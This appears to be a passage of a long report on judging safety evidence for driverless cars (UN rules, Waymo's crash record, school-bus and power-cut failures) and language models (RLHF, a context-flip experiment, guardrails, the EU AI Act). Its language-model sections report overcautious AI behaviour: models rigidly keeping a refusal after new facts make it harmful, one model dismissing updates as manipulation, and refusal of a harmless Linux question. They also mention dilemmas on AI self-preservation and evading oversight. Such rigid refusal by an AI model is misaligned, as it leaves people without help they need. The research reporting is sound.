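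Van Lier and colleagues consider the remaining risk acceptable only if there are credible limits on the harm and the people responsible can justify the risk publicly and revise their judgement later. They would reject a very unlikely catastrophe more readily than a frequent failure that is easy to contain and repair. They also ask who bears the risk and who had the power to agree to it. Many people would judge a rate of one collision per 3.85 million km differently if the victims were children walking to school rather than passengers who chose the ride.

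This approach deals with a question that statistics can't answer, but it still needs statistical evidence. The experts need to know how likely a collision is before they can accept the risk, and for rare events they have as little data as the manufacturer. Their list also contains only mismatches that somebody has thought of, and van Lier and colleagues concede that the experts will miss some. The framework relies on introducing the system gradually, and stopping if necessary, to limit the harm from those. It is a proposal, and it leaves open who would supervise the stages and what laws would enforce them.

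### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum held two votes on identical requirements because two groups of countries belong to different agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Parties to a 1958 agreement adopted a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls that version Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

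The manufacturer must write a safety case showing that the system can safely do all the driving, according to a summary of the second proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It must support the case with simulation and with tests on tracks and real roads. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, record safety data in the car, and monitor and report on performance after release.

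The rules do not set a required mileage or a maximum collision rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft avoids any single performance figure. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both texts told the forum that the texts depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

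This leaves a manufacturer free to use arguments like BMW's instead of driving 11.5 million km after every update. It also means an authority has to judge whether the sensors fail independently, or whether evidence from dry streets applies to snowy ones. The 1958 agreement makes that judgement more important, because a car made in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. If the first authority overlooks a weak assumption about the context, the car might reach other countries without anyone else examining that assumption.

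The UN Regulation was probably not in force in early October 2026. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind it, told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM reported in June that the rules would enter into force in "roughly one month". The two dates may refer to different agreements, but neither report says so, and Guichard's date is more specific. Countries in the 1998 agreement may take longer to apply the rules at home. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its safety standards "in the coming years".

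*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe. The working party is still writing guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities should interpret the requirements. A restructured draft was due at the working party's September 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

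## Waymo's school-bus violations and power-cut stoppages

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports far more driverless mileage than any other operator. By the end of June 2026 its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and they crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. But they have also failed in ways that may not show up in a crash rate. They have driven past stopped school buses that were loading children, and in December 2025 they blocked junctions across San Francisco during a power cut.

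### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). It includes crashes that were other people's fault. The human figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

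| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These percentages imply that Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with injuries of any severity where human drivers would have had 1,024, which gives a narrower interval of 79% to 85%.

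The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has had none. But the upper bound on its rate there is about 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.22, so Waymo's cars could still be more dangerous than Atlanta's drivers.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 12 junction collisions that set off an airbag, compared with 241 expected for human drivers, but in 34 front-to-rear collisions, compared with 57 expected. Careful driving can prevent most junction crashes, but it does less to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

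The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Readers could not have predicted this from the published crash rates.

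### Independent checks

Waymo's staff produce these figures, although they use a peer-reviewed method and publish the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had to report to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, since Waymo must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore.

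They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The injury-crash rate was 81% lower. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the number of injuries. The study still relies on Waymo for its mileage data and is a preprint that has yet to pass peer review.

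The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large against people driving newer cars, so the age of the cars does not explain them. Researchers using three different methods have found that Waymo has far fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers in the places it serves. Teoh and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the cars "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

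Waymo's record provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about one time in 16, so even a count of two would be weak evidence of improvement over human drivers.

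### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that, because Waymo had driven so many miles, there had probably been earlier cases (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

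Austin's school district has cameras on its buses, and by early December it had documented 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), but Waymo refused.

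On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

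Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, so that stopping for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, and any that happened before the release must have had another cause. Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers had been investigating an increase in such events, which implies that some had already been happening.

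The violations continued after the update. On 19 December an Austin camera recorded a Waymo that slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe a different kind of failure. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were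 still out.

That car asked the assistant a sensible question and acted on a wrong answer, whereas the fault Waymo had recalled was driving off to clear the bus's path. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met the district in December to discuss data on bus light patterns. Recognising active signals may therefore have been a further problem. The November update could correct the order of the car's priorities without helping the car or the assistant recognise that the lights were flashing.

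In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that the total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much the rate changed.

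Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings on the cause may not appear until 2027.

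### A failure of completeness

School buses are an ordinary part of the streets Waymo chose to serve, and the law states exactly what a driver must do, so illegally passing one is a failure of completeness. Waymo's cars handled this context at least most of the time before August 2025, when a change to another part of the software made them worse at it. An update can make a system less complete even if nobody adds a context or changes the law.

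Under ISO 21448, the faulty ranking of priorities was a specification insufficiency. Waymo had given its cars two reasonable rules, to stop for school buses and to keep out of their way, but had not ensured that the right one would take priority when they conflicted. The wrong answer in January looks more like a performance insufficiency, because the specification called for a person to identify the signals and that person did not.

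Waymo says it performs better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. But the comparison depends on how often Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each encounter a stopped bus.

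Waymo's cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Over a 36-week school year, 10,000 human violations come to about 278 a week, or 185 times as many. Waymo's cars therefore did better than human drivers in that period only if they made up more than about one in 186 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. They may have, but Waymo's statement that it handles "thousands" of such encounters a week across the country doesn't give its share in Austin.

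### Why the crash rate did not reveal it

An average can hide a context in which a system does badly, as it did for the pedestrian detector on rainy nights. Waymo's figures hid the school-bus violations both by averaging and by counting crashes, since a car can commit many such violations before it hits anyone.

Suppose one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. The 23 passes in Austin would then have had about a 2% chance of injuring a child. With ten times as many passes, the chance would still have been only about 21%. One injury would have raised Waymo's total from 183 injury crashes to 184 and left the published reduction at 82%. Parents in Austin and an insurer in Zurich can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same fleet.

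Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a much better measure of this context. An operator could calculate this rate from its own logs, but would have to check them against the buses' cameras, because a car that fails to recognise an active signal won't record a violation.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows another limit of comparing outcomes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model estimated that an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. This may show that the car reacted well, but NHTSA is also asking how the car should behave around schools at drop-off time. A careful driver might have approached a crowd of children and a double-parked SUV more slowly.

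### The San Francisco power cut

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they proceed. Waymo said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. However, the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and delays in answering them added to the congestion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

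A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 300 cars are driving in the part of the city without power, and ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every two hours, so the assistants receive 2.5 requests a minute, far fewer than they can handle.

In the power cut, each car reaches a dark signal every two minutes of driving and requests help at about one in five, or once every ten minutes. The 300 cars start by sending 30 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until about 100 cars are stopped, each for about five minutes, and the other 200 send 20 requests a minute. A third of the cars are then stationary at any moment, even though the team could have handled eight times its normal workload. The moving cars would still cross 7,000 dark signals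 in about 70 minutes.

The cars share a pool of assistants, so this problem is a failure of the whole service and appears only when many cars need help at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have found it, even if the trial were repeated thousands of times on different days, because an assistant would have answered immediately. Waymo established its confirmation process during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and the size of the fleet had since become part of the context.

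Stopping was also less safe than it would have been for one car on an ordinary day. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at about 6 pm and resumed it the next day. Waymo's crash figures would include a collision with one of the stationary cars, but not the extra fire damage to a house if a fire engine was delayed.

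A single dark signal tests completeness, because Waymo had specified what its cars should do there, and most of them did it. Dark signals across a large part of the city also brought jammed streets, emergency vehicles and a shortage of assistants. Unless Waymo had specified what to do in that case too, the combination tested the service's flexibility, which was poor. The example also shows that a list can include every element of a situation but omit their combination.

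Letting the cars cross more dark junctions without an assistant's confirmation would shorten the queue but remove a check that may sometimes prevent a crash. Hiring more assistants is safer, though most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure operators have backup assistance for catastrophic failures. The need for backup will grow if Waymo increases its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, as it reportedly plans to.

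Waymo's cars have since had trouble with police officers directing traffic, which officers often do when signals fail. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to hand signals, after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update by 6 November.

Flooding has caused Waymo's cars to drive unsafely and to block traffic. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA, because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city again on 18 November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.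 A storm, like a power cut, affects many cars at once, so weather rules that protect each car can still leave roads blocked.

### Carrying evidence from one city to the next

Waymo tests each new version of its software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operation of the service, and sets out the argument in a safety case. It bases its decision to enter a city on this process, not on a low crash rate elsewhere. It then uses the crash rate to check whether the process led to good decisions. Waymo argues that good results build confidence "that the process will yield similar safety impact results" in new areas.

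The crash figures give this argument some support. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because human drivers crash far more often in San Francisco. A system whose crash rate changes so little between cities may well perform similarly in the next one.

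But a claim about new cities rests on a sample of five cities, however many miles the cars have driven in them. If the cities were independent trials, five successes in five would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance of failure in a sixth. The true chance is probably much lower, because Waymo chooses cities it expects its cars to handle. But none of the five areas has much snow, so neither Waymo's rate nor the human one includes much driving in snow.

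The school-bus violations show a weakness in using crash rates to check Waymo's approval process. That process approved the August 2025 release, and a crash rate would have given Waymo no reason to doubt the decision. Low crash rates can show that the process is good at preventing crashes, but not that it produces cars that obey local traffic law or keep out of a fire engine's way. Waymo also combines all its software versions in the crash figures, because separating them would leave too few miles for each, so a fault that lasts two months has little effect on the total.

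If a release misjudges school buses in Austin, it will probably misjudge them in Atlanta too, because the cars run the same software. But a release that handles them well in Austin may still fail in a city where the buses have different lights or the streets have a different layout. Waymo should therefore be quicker to expect a failure in one city to recur in others than to expect a success to.

Actuaries have a method for combining local evidence with evidence from elsewhere, called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to driverless cars. In its simplest form, the estimated crash rate for a new city is

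Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere, where Z = m / (m + k)

Here m is the number of miles driven in the new city, and the constant k is the local mileage at which both sources count equally. An insurer that expects cities to differ a lot chooses a small k, so that local experience soon outweighs the rest.

Teoh and colleagues had very little data on Austin. Waymo's crash rate there was 3.6 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48, but it was based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles (mileage from Collision Repair Mag). With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's rate in the other cities was about 1.25. If k, the number of miles of evidence that rate counts for, is 2 million, the combined estimate for Austin is about 1.8. If k is 200,000, the estimate is about 3.0.

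Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the small k would have overstated the risk of injury. Someone setting a premium or granting a permit in 2024 could not have known that. Choosing k requires judging how much Austin differs from Phoenix, and the judgement may have to be different for crashes, school buses and floods.

Starting with a few cars limits the harm while Waymo gathers local evidence, but a small fleet can't reveal a shortage of remote assistants. Waymo could test for a shortage before another power cut by having every car in a city send a practice request within the same ten minutes and timing the replies.

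## Language models and the law of intended purpose

Waymo chooses the cities its cars serve, so its safety case can name them. Companies that sell language models usually don't specify a place, profession or task for them, and someone can use the same chatbot to write to a landlord, interpret a blood test and compare job applicants. Yet the European Union's AI Act ties its strictest duties mainly to a system's purpose, so companies that sell or use such models have to establish what that purpose is.

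### The curse of flexibility

In 2012 Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, described a danger of software in general, which she called the *curse of flexibility*. The designers of mechanical machines could attempt only what their materials allowed. Software has few such limits, so its designers can attempt much more than they can do safely. Leveson used "flexibility" to mean the range of things people can make software do, whereas flexibility in the 2011 standard also requires acceptable risk.

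*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) applies her argument to language models. It quotes her explanation that many serious software accidents happen because "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". Developers mostly adapted older language models, such as Google's BERT, to one task at a time, so they could write down what the task required. They now build general-purpose models, which adds requirements and makes each one harder to state and check.

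Developers partly replace the missing requirements with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. The usual criteria are that answers be helpful, honest and harmless. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that researchers at Anthropic let the people doing the ranking interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A model trained this way may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

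Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that human feedback has improved language models. The argument gives good reason to doubt that rankings can replace a specification, but it doesn't show how often the trained models fail. Developers also partly choose the curse. A payroll program runs on a computer that could run almost anything, and its makers keep it manageable by giving it one job. A company could likewise restrict a language model's users, topics and tools, although the model would lose much of the versatility customers pay for.

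### The context-flip experiment

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether language models keep following a safety rule after a new fact has made the rule harmful. In one of their scenarios, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server when a nightly compression job is due. It is sensible to log the event and wait for a colleague. But if a monitor shows that the program has changed over 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names, as ransomware does, the model should stop the program immediately, because waiting would let it destroy the rest of the files.

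The main experiment uses pairs of multiple-choice questions. Both questions in a pair describe the same scenario and offer the same actions, but one adds a short "situational update" that changes the best action. *Static accuracy* is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the right action without the update, and *situational robustness* is the share in which it does so with the update. Choi and Kwon also calculate a *brittle safety rate*. Among the scenarios that the model gets right without the update, this is the share in which it keeps the same action after the update has made that action wrong.

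For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 115 of 125 dilemmas about scarce resources correctly without the update, a static accuracy of 92%. With the update it answered 61 correctly, a situational robustness of 48.8%. It kept its original action in 59 of the 115 that it had got right, so its brittle safety rate was 51.3%. Choi and Kwon combine the two accuracy scores with a harmonic mean:

2 × 92 × 48.8 / (92 + 48.8) = 63.8

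An ordinary average would be 70.4. The harmonic mean is lower because it penalises a model that does well on only one of the two scores.

The safety questions come from PacifAIst, a set of dilemmas for AI systems. Choi and Kwon used 351 of them: 126 that set the AI's survival against human safety, 125 about scarce resources, and 100 about whether the AI would deceive people or evade oversight to reach its goals. For comparison, they took 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from Social IQa, which test everyday knowledge and social understanding, and wrote updates for those too.

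They tested twelve models. The table gives six of them, with the three groups of safety dilemmas pooled.

| Model | Static accuracy | Situational robustness | Kept the old action, safety | Kept the old answer, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 84% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 83% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 78% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 62% | 38% | 22% |
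| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 56% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 27% | 78% | 22% |
| Average of all twelve | 87% | 68% | 32% | 15% |

A buyer who looked only at static accuracy would see little difference between these models, and might even choose Llama 3.1 8B, which did far worse than the others after the updates. On the dilemmas about scarce resources, all twelve models had static accuracy above 90%, but brittle safety rates from 13.7% to 90.0%.

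Static accuracy resembles a measure of context completeness. Situational robustness resembles a measure of flexibility, because the update takes the model outside the circumstances in which its rule made sense. Situational robustness can be calculated as a proportion only because Choi and Kwon chose which updates to include.

### Whether the problem is specific to safety

All twelve models kept the old answer more often on safety dilemmas than on everyday questions, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Choi and Kwon conclude that the problem is specific to safety, rather than a general weakness at using new information. The average supports this, but the evidence for some models is weak. Each everyday set had only 100 questions, so a gap of less than roughly seven points could easily be chance. The gap was 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 6.4 for Grok-4.20.

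The language model that wrote all the updates, Gemini 3 Flash, also had different instructions for the two kinds. Each update to an everyday question had to support exactly one new answer unambiguously, while Choi and Kwon say that the instructions for the safety dilemmas left room for ethical ambiguity. A clear update is easier to follow than an ambiguous one, so this difference should have made models less likely to keep the old answer on everyday questions, and it may explain part of the gap. Choi and Kwon argue that it should have made models more likely to keep the old answer on those questions.

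This is probably only part of the explanation. Two people checked 88 of the safety updates, with a third settling disagreements, and found that 83 made the new answer a reasonable best choice. Choi and Kwon also had GPT-5.4 mini write new updates for 51 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had the highest brittle safety rate of the four models they retested (50%, compared with 52% before), but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 16% to 27%. Gemini may have found updates by a model from its own family easier to follow, although 51 dilemmas are too few to be sure.

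### Rigid rules or reasonable distrust

To find out why models kept the old action, Choi and Kwon had eleven of them write open-ended answers and classified 121 failures. Ten of the models mentioned the update every time, so they had not overlooked it. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned it in only 59% of its failures and often gave a bare refusal, which suggests it had trouble with the task itself. In 76% of all the failures, the model wrote that it would refuse that kind of action in any situation.

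Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the new information as invented or manipulative in 67% of its 21 failures, compared with 3% for the nine other models that understood the task. In one case, it was asked to run a hidden process to save an important research result and answered that the scenario seemed designed to make covert action look necessary.

That reaction may be sensible, because attackers also invent emergencies to persuade models to break rules, and the model has only the text to judge by. Choi and Kwon reply that Claude never doubted the updates to everyday questions, so it was not suspicious of updates in general. But a careful person would also check a claim more thoroughly if acting on it meant deceiving a supervisor than if it was about a friend moving house. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that their score may partly measure justified scepticism. They did not test whether models believe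 false updates, and they warn that training models to accept updates more readily could make them easier to manipulate.

The test has other limits. It requires a fixed list of actions and an outcome that makes one of them clearly best, which excludes many real decisions. Someone who thinks an AI should never act covertly, whatever the consequences, would count some of the failures as successes. The results also describe particular versions of these models, several of which now have successors.

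### Guardrails that see only the action

Companies often use a *guardrail*, a separate check on a model's outputs and actions before they reach the outside world. Choi and Kwon tested four guardrails on 24 scenarios like the ransomware attack, in which the cautious action had become harmful. Three of the guardrails received only the proposed action. They were a filter that searches for dangerous commands, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, and a language model applying a fixed company policy. None of the three caught any of the 24 harmful actions, and the language model also blocked 6 of the 24 correct ones.

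This is almost inevitable, because "log the event and wait" contains nothing dangerous. A guardrail that blocked it without information about what was happening on the server would also block many sensible, cautious actions. The fourth guardrail, a language model that also received the state of the server or machine, caught all 24 harmful actions and blocked none of the correct ones.

Choi and Kwon treat that perfect score as an upper limit, since the guardrail received the same information that made the right action clear. Even without this advantage, a guardrail that succeeded in all 24 cases could still miss up to about 12% of similar ones, by the calculation used earlier for clean driving records. The finding that the guardrail needs readings from where the model works is more likely to hold up. The company that runs the server has these readings, but the company that trained the model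 usually does not.

### Whether broad training helps

Language models learn from much more varied data than the sepsis alarm or the arc detector did, which may make them less sensitive to changed conditions. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the EU's robustness rules, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) write that large and diverse data sets make a system more robust to variation and noise. The general gain reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* and the small losses in the 2026 evaluation of tabular models are consistent with this.

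The results on everyday questions in the context-flip experiment also give some support to this view. The models kept an outdated answer only 15% of the time, even though their developers can't have trained them for each of these updates. A model that had learned only fixed responses to familiar questions should have done much worse. But the experiment didn't include a narrowly trained model for comparison, so it can't show how much of this ability comes from broad training.

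Testing a model on records from a new population shows how much its average accuracy falls when the cases change, but not whether the model will reverse its decision when a single new fact reverses the right answer. The paired questions test this. Because the two versions of each question differ only in the update, a change of answer must come from the update or from chance. The results don't show why one model adapts better than another, since the twelve models differ in size, training data and safety training.

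The two Llama models show how hard these causes are to separate. The 70-billion-parameter version kept the old action in 38% of safety dilemmas, compared with 78% for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the two did equally badly on everyday questions. A larger model or better training may have helped with one kind of update and not the other. To isolate the effect of broad training, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on narrow data and one on broad data, and give them the same pairs of questions. The current evidence is compatible with broad training improving a model's general grasp of new circumstances while its safety training still makes it too rigid in some of them.

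### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's concept of *intended purpose* resembles the engineers' context of use. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Evidence of what the provider intends includes its instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales material. A provider therefore can't rely on a restriction in the manual while its advertisements promote the restricted use.

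*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that people could predict from human behaviour or from the way other systems interact with the product. In the 2011 standard's terms, the intended purpose covers the specified contexts, and foreseeable misuse covers the most predictable of the unspecified ones. Neither definition covers situations that nobody could reasonably have predicted, which are the hardest part of an open context.

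White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition of misuse doesn't explain whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose mostly answers this objection, because it refers to the provider's intention. The objection is stronger for products that several companies build and adapt in turn, since the role of provider can pass from one company to another.

The Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in health care, education, employment and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and robust enough. They must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal demonstration that the system meets the requirements. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, so the same software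 can be high-risk in one office but not in another.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report on systems that change after release, notes that purpose and risk are harder to determine for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A provider could describe its chatbot as an "assistant for any task", which, taken literally, would include high-risk tasks, or it could list forbidden uses and rely on customers to comply.

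A recent amendment relies less on declared purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing the sexual abuse of children. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The provider of an image generator therefore can't escape the ban by declaring a harmless purpose.

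The same regulation relies more heavily on declared purpose when it defines a *safety component*, a term that helps determine whether AI inside a product such as a machine is high-risk. Software performs a safety function if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes software meant only for convenience or efficiency. This definition gives providers clarity, but also some influence over how strictly the law treats their products.

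### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. These rules depend on what a model can do, so they apply even if its provider has declared no purpose for it. The provider must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale harm to public health or security.

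CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it may be different companies, each with its own duties. A chatbot maker that uses its own model has both sets of duties. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*.

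A customer may also retrain a model, for example on its own documents. The Act does not specify when this makes the customer the provider of a new model, so the Commission issued guidance in July 2025. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidance's main test is whether the retraining uses at least about a third as much computation as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the customer would have to use about 10²⁴ to meet the test, far more than most companies could afford.

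This test may be a reasonable way to identify a new model, but it is a poor measure of a change in context. A company can turn a general chatbot into a recruitment tool by typing "rank these applicants", without any retraining. The Act covers this case through its rules for systems, so a customer that is far below the limit for models can still become the provider of a high-risk system.

### When the duties begin

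The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before many of those duties would have started. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
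| New bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

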